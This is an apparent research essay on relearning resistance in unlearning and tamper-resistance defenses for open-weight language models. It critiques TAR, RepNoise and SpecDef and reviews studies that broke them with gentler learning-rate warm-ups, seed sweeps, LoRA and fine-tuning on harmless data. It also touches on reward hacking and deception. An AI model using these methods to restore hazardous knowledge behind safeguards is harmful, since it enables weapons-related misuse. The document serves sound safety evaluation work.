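# Relearning resistance as a safety metric, and how optimizing for it goes wrong

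## What a relearning test measures and what slow relearning can show

A relearning test checks whether a neural network has really lost a behavior that its developers trained out of it. The tester takes a copy of the model, trains it toward the unwanted behavior, and counts the training steps until the behavior returns. If it returns after twenty steps, the model had probably kept most of it. If it takes two thousand steps, the result is harder to interpret, and researchers have often been too quick to draw conclusions.

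The test depends on how networks learn. A network's behavior depends on its weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Gradient descent, the standard method, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Each move is a step, and one pass through the training data is an epoch. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. If it is too small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss rises sharply, which is called divergence. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient from a small batch of examples by the learning rate, while Adam, a common choice for language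 models, keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset.

All of these choices affect the step count, so a relearning test measures a model together with a training procedure. Researchers use the word "attack" for any fine-tuning run meant to bring the behavior back, even one run by the developer's own testers.

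Most relearning tests come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining from scratch. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the goal as making the unlearned model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model that never saw the data. The same test could be used for learned habits such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. But nearly all the evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, private facts and harmful fine-tuning. Habits may behave differently, because a capable model might pick one up within a few training steps without any prior trace of it, which is less likely for a specific fact.

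### Where the measure came from

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to make image classifiers forget chosen images. They compared their method, which adds carefully shaped noise to the weights, with methods that needed less compute, such as training with the loss reversed or with random labels on the images to forget. These other methods did well when judged by errors. On a set of ten celebrities' faces, the network trained with the loss reversed misclassified every image of the celebrity it was supposed to forget, as did a network retrained without those images.

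Another measure was relearning time, the number of epochs the network needed to relearn the forgotten images until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. Networks treated with the methods that needed little compute relearned very quickly, so their weights had lost little information about the images. Networks treated with the noise method took longer, and their relearning times were closer to that of a network that had never seen the images.

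Their description of the measure says that relearning should be "ideally slow" and also that it should resemble relearning in a network without the data. These two standards can conflict, as the error measurements in the same experiments show. A network that had never seen a particular hundred of the face images still got about 85% of them right, because it had seen other pictures of the same people. A network that had perfectly forgotten those images would therefore get about 15% of them wrong, and one that got them all wrong would be further from the goal. By the same reasoning, relearning should be as slow as it is in a network that never saw the data, and making it slower than that is no improvement.

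Later work tended to keep the simpler standard. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of epochs a model needs to regain its original accuracy on the removed data. It infers that if this time is short, the model probably retains information, and that otherwise the model is close to one that never saw the data, so the unlearning worked. The second inference is weak because it treats a lack of evidence of retained information as proof of success. The survey does warn that counting epochs to the original accuracy can mislead, and it lists an index that compares the model's relearning with that of a retrained model.

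### Recovery time, precisely

A definition that leaves less room comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the released model and $\mathcal{A}$ an attack protocol, which fixes which weights the attack may change, the optimizer, the rule for the step size and any random sampling of examples. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ be the average loss on the attack's dataset after $t$ steps, and $\epsilon$ a threshold that counts as recovery. The recovery time is

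$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

the first step at which the expected loss reaches the threshold, and infinity if it never does. The expectation averages over chance in the attack, such as the order of the examples. For a whole family of attacks the relevant number is the smallest recovery time that any of them achieves, the worst-case recovery time, since a real attacker may use whichever works best.

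Experiments usually use a measure that is easier to interpret than the loss. For hazardous knowledge, this is most often the score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 questions.

The choice of threshold needs more thought than it tends to get. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted a model as recovered once it passed 60% on WMDP-bio. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored only 48% before any attack, even with no unlearning. It therefore needed 93 training steps to reach 60% at the lowest learning rate tested and 10 at the highest. A version unlearned with ELM, a published method, started at 20% and needed 120 and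 20 steps. Unlearning multiplied the number of steps needed by only about 1.3 at the lowest rate and 2 at the highest, far less than the drop from 48% to 20% would suggest.

The interval between accuracy checks also limits how precisely a test can measure relearning speed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues checked accuracy every 25 steps when they attacked two models, one of which had never seen the hazardous biology texts because its developers had filtered them out of the training data. The filtered model first reached 60% on the training questions after a median of 150 steps and the unfiltered one after 125, a gap of exactly one checking interval. Accuracy could also fall back below 60% after first reaching it.

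The formula assigns infinity to a run that never recovers, but every test has a step budget, so a run that hasn't recovered by the end shows only that recovery takes longer than the budget. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In one experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, with a small classifier on top of a language model, the budget was 500 steps and the threshold was 70% accuracy on validation data. At one setting the classifier crossed the threshold after a median of 306 steps. At the next slower setting none of five runs crossed it, yet they finished with 66% accuracy on the test data, which suggests late recovery rather than resistance. Dropping censored runs from the average would make the model look less resistant than it is, and recording them as "never" would make it look more resistant.

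Finally, the recovered model has to work, because an attack that restores the hazardous answers but wrecks everything else has gained little. The definition can therefore limit how much general ability the model may lose. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and treated a run as broken once perplexity had doubled. They count a collapsed model as a success for the defense. That is defensible, but each of their step counts gives the steps until either recovery or collapse, so a count is easy to misread and close to useless without the outcome. For the untreated Llama model at the highest learning rate, "10" means that accuracy passed 60% after ten steps, while for a model with their own protection it means that the attack had ruined the model by then, with accuracy still near 20%.

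### Fast relearning tells more than slow relearning

The best evidence that fast relearning reveals knowledge the model kept comes from attacks whose data do not contain the answers. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a small Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities until it got none of them right. When they then fine-tuned it on a tenth of those facts, between 18% and 68% of the others came back, depending on which of six standard unlearning methods was used. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless instructions unrelated to the celebrities brought back between 14% and 33%. The attack data could not have taught the model these facts, so they must have been in the weights throughout.

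They also looked for the mechanism by estimating how much each neuron pushed toward or against the right answer before and after unlearning. Most of the neurons that had supported the answer still supported it afterward. Unlearning had mainly added neurons that worked against it, and a little further training was enough to disturb the balance between the two groups.

When the attack data do contain the answers, the inference is weaker. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues constructed an extreme case with a single weight. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the target output is $X$, and the model computes $aX$ with $a = 0$. Its output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero. The model had never held the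 answer, but it could learn the task in one step because the input already had the right form and training only had to make the model use it.

The same problem arose in a less artificial form when they trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic and then made it unlearn two of the topics. A copy that had never been trained on the news data learned the two topics in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. Ordinary pretraining had evidently supplied most of what the task required. Fast relearning therefore shows that the model holds something useful for the behavior. To show that it held the behavior itself, a tester needs to know how fast a comparable model not trained on the behavior's data would learn it.

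The scrubbed model took about 252 steps, more than three times as long as the copy that had never learned the topics. This is hard to explain if slow relearning means a model is close to one that never saw the data, because then the copy that never learned the topics should have been the slowest. The comparison is imperfect because that copy was also much worse at the topics the scrubbed model was supposed to retain, but it suggests that something in the scrubbed weights was interfering with learning.

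Slow relearning has at least three possible explanations. The desired one is removal, meaning the model no longer contains what produced the behavior and has to learn it as if for the first time.

Under obstruction, the basis of the behavior remains, but training toward it becomes slow, unstable or destructive. The cleanest example is SpecDef, a protection designed by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. It rewrites a few layers so that the model computes practically the same outputs, but its loss becomes so steep in some directions that learning steps overshoot. Scores on WMDP and on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. The procedure cannot have removed any knowledge, because the model answers as it did before. Yet with a strong enough setting, every attack the team ran with the usual optimizer, at each of five learning rates, ended in collapse.

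Slow relearning can also mean that the attack was weak. One of the models in the same experiments had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that steers a model's internal activity on hazardous text toward random values. At a learning rate of one millionth, it failed to reach 60% within the budget of 510 steps. At thirty times that rate, the same model got there in 23 steps. A tester who had tried only the low rate could have reported that the model was robust. Such overestimates seem to be common. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams who attacked the best defenses found that they held for only several hundred.

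The closest evidence for a trained-out behavior, as opposed to knowledge, supports the same conclusion. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes models trained to stop deceiving and then hardened against a simulated attack. The hardening withstood an attack with ten example pairs but failed against one with twenty-five, and doubling the number of steps in the simulation changed neither result. Deception is closer to reward hacking than answering biology questions is, but this is one experiment on a different behavior.

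The three explanations can also be true together, in any proportion. A step count by itself cannot separate them.

### Two claims that a test might support

People who report slow relearning may be claiming either that the behavior is gone or that it is harder to bring back than it was. The second claim doesn't depend on whether the model has lost anything, but recovery must stay as slow as reported under the attacks the claim is meant to cover.

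Whether a developer needs to remove knowledge or only suppress it depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require a person's data to be truly removed, whereas filtering out harmful knowledge may only require that the model not express it. Suppressing the output is clearly not enough for a model whose weights anyone can download, so a claim about how much training it takes to recover the knowledge becomes interesting there.

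Relearning resistance can be valuable even when obstruction is the whole explanation. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers have varying skill and money. The aim in the safety regime is to prevent accidental misuse, harden a model's safeguards and limit the developer's liability. The celebrity facts that returned after harmless instruction training belong to this regime. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service logs won't search for an optimizer that gets around an obstacle, so an obstacle that keeps hazardous knowledge from returning during such training is useful whether or not the weights still contain that knowledge. Adding one also takes little time. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

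However, SpecDef slows all training, including training toward harmless goals, so the customer service company may be unable to fine-tune the model at all. A safeguard that protects against accidents by preventing ordinary use would have to justify that loss, which the step count on hazardous data doesn't measure.

The claim that slow relearning makes an attack expensive is weaker for motivated attackers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that someone who understands such a defense can restore fast training by enlarging the model, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the obstacle's strength. Squaring the strength roughly doubles the required enlargement. They conclude that such methods give only limited security. Their analysis also leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, for whom recovery time is irrelevant.

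The safety regime seems to fit reward hacking better, since the usual worry is that a developer's own later training will revive the habit. No experiment discussed here tests that. A cost claim also covers only what happens under fine-tuning. If the basis of the habit is still in the model, an unusual task in deployment might bring it out without any further training, so a developer who worries about that needs the removal claim.

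### Three roles for one number

How far a recovery time can be trusted also depends on how people used it before reporting it. Its mildest use is as a diagnostic. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from an image-classification-style evaluation. After unlearning is complete, the test trains a copy of the model on the forgotten data for five epochs, using Adam at a single learning rate. The result is reported alongside other measures, including the gap in accuracy to a model retrained without that data. A single fixed attack is a weak test, but at least nobody optimized the model to improve the result.

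In its second role, recovery time becomes a training objective. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, sum up, over the steps of an attack, how far the loss on the forgotten data still lies above its minimum. The total is the area under the relearning curve, and they design their unlearning method to make it large, on the view that more effort to relearn indicates "effective removal" of the data's influence. For gradient descent on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl) they prove that the delay is at most

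$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^{*})\bigr),$$

where $\theta^{*}$ are the weights that fit the forgotten data best, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights. Their ratio, the condition number, is high when the loss forms a long narrow valley, in which gradient descent makes slow progress.

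Both factors can grow without the model losing any information. The loss gap grows if the model becomes confidently wrong about the forgotten data. A model never trained on that data would be closer to ignorance. The condition number describes how hard the loss surface is for one kind of optimizer to descend. The formula is also only an upper bound on the delay, so raising it does not guarantee a longer delay. The method mixes random noise into the weights while increasing the loss on the forgotten data, and the noise may well destroy some of what the model had learned, perhaps a good deal. The delay score can't show how much, because making relearning harder without removing anything would raise it equally.

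The remaining role of a relearning test is as an acceptance criterion, a rule that a model may be released if its recovery time exceeds some number. Here no training signal flows from the test into the weights, but a developer who builds several versions and keeps the one that passes, or adjusts a method until it passes, is still selecting for slowness. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe choosing SpecDef's layers and strength by trial against test losses, as part of what they call a "certification" process. They state that the result is obstruction. Someone who tuned a less transparent method in the same way might not notice this.

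This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the 2019 image experiments, slow relearning was a reasonable sign of removal, since nobody had yet tried to produce it deliberately and models relearned quickly after simple methods that hid information. Selecting for slow relearning changes which models get tested. Removing information is difficult, and much of the unlearning literature consists of methods that failed at it, while obstructing gradient descent can take a few seconds of arithmetic on a handful of layers. If both score the same, a developer who optimizes the score should expect to find obstruction first, even without intending to.

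## What a model learns when it is trained to relearn slowly

To train a model to relearn slowly, developers need to estimate during training how an attack would go, and they usually do this by running one. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy toward the unwanted behavior for a few dozen steps, measure how much of the behavior came back, and change the original weights so that the same attack would do worse. After many rounds, the model should resist relearning. The method comes from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly, but here developers use it to make the model bad at learning one particular task.

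A prominent example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed for models whose weights anyone can download. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applies it mainly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to stop people from recovering hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### The simulated attack, step by step

TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning method called Random Mapping, which trains the model until its activations on hazardous text line up with random vectors. This stage is meant to lower the model's score on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, and it doesn't have to survive an attack.

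The second stage is a loop inside a loop. In each round, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop. It then tests the copy on hazardous text and computes the gradient of a loss at the copy's weights. The program repeats this for several sampled attacks and averages the gradients. Separately, it computes a second gradient at the original weights, from harmless text. It updates the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients and throws the copies away. For hazardous knowledge there were 750 rounds of this outer loop, and the attacked copies had four times the weight of the harmless text. In symbols, the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

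$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is supposed to preserve ordinary ability. It sums two quantities computed on harmless text: the usual loss for predicting the next word, and the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had at the start of this stage.

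Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters each of the 64 attack steps. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked weights as $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total change the attack made to the weights, and treating $\delta$ as a constant. The gradient at the attacked weights then applies directly to the original ones.

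The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, the loss on the attacked copy, mattered a great deal. An earlier method by Henderson and colleagues (2023) tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, it learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low, so the attack recovered well before it ended. The TAR team caught this gaming during development and, to prevent it, switched to a loss based on entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words, and it is highest when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. TAR trains the attacked copy toward high entropy on hazardous text. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from the first step to the last.

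Other methods have the same structure. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, a survey of 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning, write the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h).$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ trains the released model to refuse harmful requests and stay useful. The simulated attack uses the data $\mathcal{D}_h$, and $R$ is a penalty on the weights $\theta'$ that the attack reaches. In TAR, $R$ is the negative entropy. In other methods, it may measure how much the attack reduced refusal.

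### What the objective leaves open

Every term in this formula is evaluated at either the released weights $\theta$ or the endpoint $\theta'$ of the simulated attack. An attack with different data, optimizer or learning-rate schedule ends at different weights, where the formula measures nothing. Sampling several attacks adds more endpoints, but only for attacks the defender chose.

The formula also does not specify how steep the loss should be around the released weights. The alignment loss depends on the model's outputs, and two models with the same outputs can differ in how steep the loss is around their weights, which SpecDef exploits. No term compares the model with a reference model that never saw the hazardous data. What the weights still contain affects the objective only through what a particular attack can do with it.

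Two models could behave identically before any attack even though model A never had the hazardous knowledge and model B has all of it. The loss around B's weights is so steep that the attacker's steps overshoot and leave the attacker's copy producing noise. After 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, A has learned a little and predicts the next word of a biology paper with a language model's ordinary confidence, while B spreads its probability over thousands of words. TAR's penalty is therefore much lower for B than for A. If training happened to reach A, the outcome the developers want, the penalty would push the weights away from it and toward something like B.

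This happens because the target is a model that finds every word equally likely, and such a model has lost the ability to read the text at all. A model that knows nothing about virology still knows that an article usually precedes a noun. Removing the virology knowledge, however carefully, would therefore not produce the target after an attack that teaches the model to predict the text. One could design a penalty that stops falling once the attacked copy does no better than an attacked reference model. A and B would then tie, and training would settle on whichever was easier to reach.

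Obstructing relearning is probably easier than deleting the knowledge there too. Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with harmless biology, so deleting it tends to disturb what the retain term protects. Making the loss steep in a few directions doesn't raise the retain term, which depends only on outputs and internal activity at the released weights. TAR's simplified gradient leaves out how the attack's path depends on its starting point, so it isn't designed to create steepness. Selection can still produce steepness if the developers keep taking steps that lower the objective.

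The argument doesn't depend on the behavior being knowledge. A developer could train a model against simulated relearning of reward hacking by letting $R$ be the rate of hacking after a short simulated run, and this objective would leave the same quantities open. But the experiments described below all concern hazardous knowledge or harmful answers, so for reward hacking the argument rests only on the form of the objective.

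### What TAR's developers claimed

Tamirisa and colleagues first posted their TAR paper in August 2024 and last revised it in February 2025, weakening its main claim in the process. They originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in a test with 28 attacks. In the later version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" in the abstract and list 26 attacks in the introduction. One version with the new abstract still reports 28 attacks and 5,000 steps in its results, so anyone who cites a number for TAR's resistance should say which version it comes from.

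TAR's results look strong in both the conference version of the paper and an earlier one. Without any defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark correctly. In the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues report 28.1% for the TAR model before any attack and 35.2% on average after the attacks, while the model treated with RMU went from 31.2% to 64.9%. The earlier version gave lower averages after attack, 31.3% for TAR and 57.7% for RMU. The conference version averages over repeated runs with different random seeds, and there is no mention of this in the earlier table's caption. TAR's advantage over RMU did not shrink in the conference version.

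The TAR team also reported that the resistance outlasted the simulated attacks. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, more than fifteen times the length of the inner loop, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A model treated with another unlearning method, LLMU, lost its protection in under 20 steps. The TAR team took this as evidence that their method generalizes. But a loss of 7 means that the model gives the correct next word a probability of roughly one in a thousand, even after 1,000 steps of training on that kind of text. A model that merely lacked the hazardous facts would do far better, since most words in a technical paper are not hazardous facts. The high loss looks more like the result of a broken training run than of missing knowledge.

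The averages also don't show how individual attacks went. Two of the 28 used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. TAR did not withstand those two, as the team reported in their analysis, but two failures have little effect on the average. If a model stayed at 25% under 26 attacks and rose to 65% under two, its average would be about 28%, which looks like a near-perfect defense.

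The team chose many of the test attacks early and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of the method. This is a sensible way to build a defense, but the final model survived attacks that had partly guided its development, so its score on them is an optimistic estimate of how it would do against attacks nobody had thought of.

TAR worked much less well on a behavior than on knowledge. It was also used to make the model's refusals of harmful requests survive fine-tuning. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around the refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the same model without TAR. This result is more relevant than the knowledge results for applying TAR to reward hacking, which is also a behavior.

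### The re-evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google tested the claims on the TAR team's released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They began by repeating three of the original attacks with the original code, running each five times and changing only the random seed. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%.

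The five runs reproduced these figures in the sense that each fell within the range of outcomes, but that range was wide. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs raised accuracy on the biology questions from about 25% to more than 60%, close to the model's score before any unlearning. The original figures were real results, but they depended a lot on luck. Averaging over seeds, as TAR's conference version does, better represents a typical run but understates the threat, because an attacker can keep the best run.

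Qi and colleagues next looked at why some runs had failed. In the failing configurations, the attacker's loss spiked during the first few steps and the gradients were very large. They suspected that these steps damaged the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair. To test this, they took one of the original attacks and extended its warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, from 30 steps to 100. They also let the learning rate decline slowly afterward. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the accuracy.

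The test changed two things at once, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the warm-up. But the spike occurred in the first few steps, before the later decline in the learning rate could have mattered, so the warm-up likely caused the improvement.

The attack data were the hazardous texts themselves, so a smooth run might still have taught the model the answers from scratch. Qi and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the TAR model, with the same gentle schedule, on only the harmless data that the TAR team had used to preserve ordinary ability. Accuracy on the hazardous questions largely came back again. The knowledge must have been in the weights, as with the celebrity facts that returned after harmless training.

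An earlier release of the TAR model showed this without any fine-tuning. It scored at the level of guessing on the benchmark's standard format, where the model's scores for the four option letters determine its answer. When the testers put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and had a person or another model read its free-text answers, it got more than 45% right. Every recovery time depends on the score before the attack, and that score was low partly because of how the testers asked the questions.

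The TAR team had meanwhile released a second version of the model on their own initiative. They had found that the many biology texts in their harmless data weakened the unlearning, so they removed these texts and trained again. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues used the second version for most of the tests. It no longer gave away answers when the format changed, but it had become much worse at harmless biology. It often produced nonsense when asked basic questions, such as what microbiology is. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older language model, to measure how predictable the answers were. The second TAR model's answers were less predictable, with a perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original model's.

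The damage went well beyond biology, as the scores from Qi and colleagues' tests show (all in percent).

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Sorry-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
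| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR team measured general ability on MMLU, where the loss of about ten points looks moderate, but the model could barely solve mathematics problems. The difference is probably due to the form of the tests. On MMLU the model only has to give one letter a higher probability than the other three, while a mathematics problem requires several coherent sentences, and Qi and colleagues found that the TAR models often wrote nonsense on such tasks. The last two rows show that the model also became more likely to help with harmful requests in general, which is a problem for a safety method. Qi and colleagues think the extra training may have undone some of its original refusal training.

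These losses also affect how to interpret the attack results, because slow recovery means less if the resistant model is already broken. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly note that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong resistance and a useless model. Their retain term was meant to prevent this, but it only covered the harmless text they sampled.

### Why the spike fits the simulated attacker

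A short calculation shows why a few small steps at the beginning can defeat a defense of this kind. Let $g$ be the gradient at the released weights, $d$ the direction in which the attacker's optimizer moves, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. After one step the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta-\eta d)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\eta\,g^{\top}d+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^{2}\,d^{\top}Hd.$$

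The middle term is the progress the step makes, and the last term is the loss added by overshooting. If the defender's training makes the curvature large enough, overshooting outweighs progress at the learning rate the simulated attacker uses, and the loss goes up. But progress is proportional to $\eta$, while overshooting is proportional to $\eta^2$. If an attacker makes the first step a hundred times smaller, progress falls to a hundredth and overshooting to a ten-thousandth. As long as the gradient still points toward the behavior, a small enough step will lower the loss.

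The formula also suggests a small correction to Qi and colleagues' explanation. They suspect that the huge gradients led to oversized changes in the weights, but all the attacks in their test used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose rescaling cancels much of the gradient's size. Steepness alone is a sufficient explanation, because even a step of normal length overshoots if the loss curves sharply enough.

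By the time the warm-up brings the learning rate to its full value, the spike no longer occurs. The early steps must have carried the model out of the steep region, which therefore lies close to the released weights, where the simulated attacks always began. Those attacks lasted only 64 steps. An attacker who uses a 100-step warm-up stays below two-thirds of the full learning rate for the whole period the defense was trained on, so the defense has little to act on.

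If the model had lost the knowledge, the size of the first steps would matter much less. A gentler start adds no information about biology, so it can only help an attack that was obstructed, meaning that it was failing because of numerical instability. The obstacle was specific to a certain kind of attack because the training had encountered only that kind. A sweep over learning rates would have shown the same weakness.

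The TAR team had noticed the same failure with the earlier objective, where the attacker's loss exploded at first and then came down. Their entropy loss did suppress the later recovery in the simulation. In the real attacks, the loss still exploded, and the damage now lasted unless the attacker took care at the start, so the fix had led to a more durable form of the same gaming.

### RepNoise

RepNoise, a defense that Domenic Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions and answers looks like random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that an attack would build on. The training doesn't simulate an attack. In the original results, Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

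Qi and colleagues found that the original test code presented the training examples in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. When they shuffled the data and ran five seeds, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates left the model almost as harmful as the same model without any defense. A standard training program from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use for fine-tuning, broke the defense more reliably than the original code did. A single run of the defenders' own program was therefore a very favorable test, though nothing suggests that they chose it for that reason.

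Then Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on just 100 examples that contained no harmful questions. One set paired harmless questions with answers in a changed persona and tone, and the other came from an ordinary collection of instructions. Either set restored much of the harmful behavior. So the ability to answer harmful questions had survived a procedure designed to remove the information behind it. The procedure optimized for noise in the model's internal activity, and the model met that target without losing the ability.

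### Fifteen defenses and one assumed attacker

TAR and RepNoise are only two cases, and Qi and colleagues may have picked easy ones. Zloczower and colleagues looked at 15 defenses, ten from 2025 or later, and sorted them into four templates by the kind of loss they add to the alignment loss.

| Template | What the defender trains for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behavior survives small disturbances of the weights or internal activity | Vaccine, LoX |
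| Information removal | Internal activity on harmful text carries no useful structure | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A simulated attack ends at weights with some chosen property | TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Progress on harmful data damages performance on harmless data | SEAM, SDD |

Seven of the 15, including TAR, use the look-ahead template alone or in combination. This template is the general objective given earlier, and its effect depends on the penalty.

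The templates follow two strategies. Twelve defenses use what Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which shapes the loss around the released weights so that an attacker makes no progress by descending it. The other three are self-destructing. They let the attacker restore the harmful behavior but make the model's general ability collapse in the process. CTRAP simulates a harmful step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers harmless inputs with a fixed error symbol. SEAM shapes the gradients so that lowering the loss on harmful data raises it on harmless data. SDD trains the model to reply to harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant answers, and undoing this behavior also damages its ability to follow instructions.

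Self-destructing defenses show clearly why recovery time is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. If only working models count as recovered, a model that collapses under every attack in the test has an infinite recovery time, even though its knowledge was never removed. The designers of these defenses say openly that they rely on collapse, and nobody would mistake their result for removal. But a test that reports only the step count would rank such a model above one from which the knowledge had actually been removed.

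All 15 defenses assume an attacker who tries only to lower the loss on harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues consider this a shared blind spot, because a real attacker wants a model that is harmful and still useful, and can choose the training data, loss and schedule with the defense in mind. They ran attacks without this assumption against six of the defenses, covering both strategies. Harmful answers increased on every protected model, and general ability was mostly preserved. They did not attack TAR or RepNoise, so their claim that the attack breaks all the mechanisms rests, for some mechanisms, on testing only a sample of the defenses. The claim is consistent with what Qi and colleagues found for TAR and RepNoise using other methods.

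Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to each defense enforcing its property only locally, around the released weights or along the path of the expected attack. They conjecture that any defense that leaves the capability in the model and only blocks access to it will fail against an attacker who adapts. Testing six defenses cannot establish this for every possible method. They also acknowledge that real removal is currently expensive and that models treated with unlearning methods are themselves vulnerable to relearning.

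Researchers had already met this problem in image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that defenses gave a false sense of security if they obscured the gradients an attacker needed.

### Whether the defenses still raise the cost

The developers of both defenses had acknowledged some limits. Rosati and colleagues had written that high learning rates could break through RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues had said that TAR was not robust to LoRA attacks, but suggested that future work could easily fix this because they had shown they could patch particular vulnerabilities. Patching may well work for each attack in turn, but it also fits the defense to a list of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves count the choice of simulated attacks among the factors that decide whether TAR works at all.

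Qi and colleagues write that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They also consider protection against weaker threats, such as users who remove a safeguard by accident, worth having as long as developers state which threat they are defending against. They add that making attacks harder on average doesn't make a model secure in the worst case.

The concession is fair, but the extra work for an attacker seems small. With TAR, an attacker who knows nothing about the defense has to repeat a 1,000-step run a few times, and one who has seen the loss curve has to change a setting. An obstacle could help most against accidental removal. Yet many people routinely warm up the learning rate gradually and then lower it slowly, without thinking about safeguards, and under those settings training on harmless data brought back most of the hazardous knowledge TAR was meant to remove.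 RepNoise's protection failed after training on 100 harmless examples.

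## Changing relearning speed while the model's outputs stay the same

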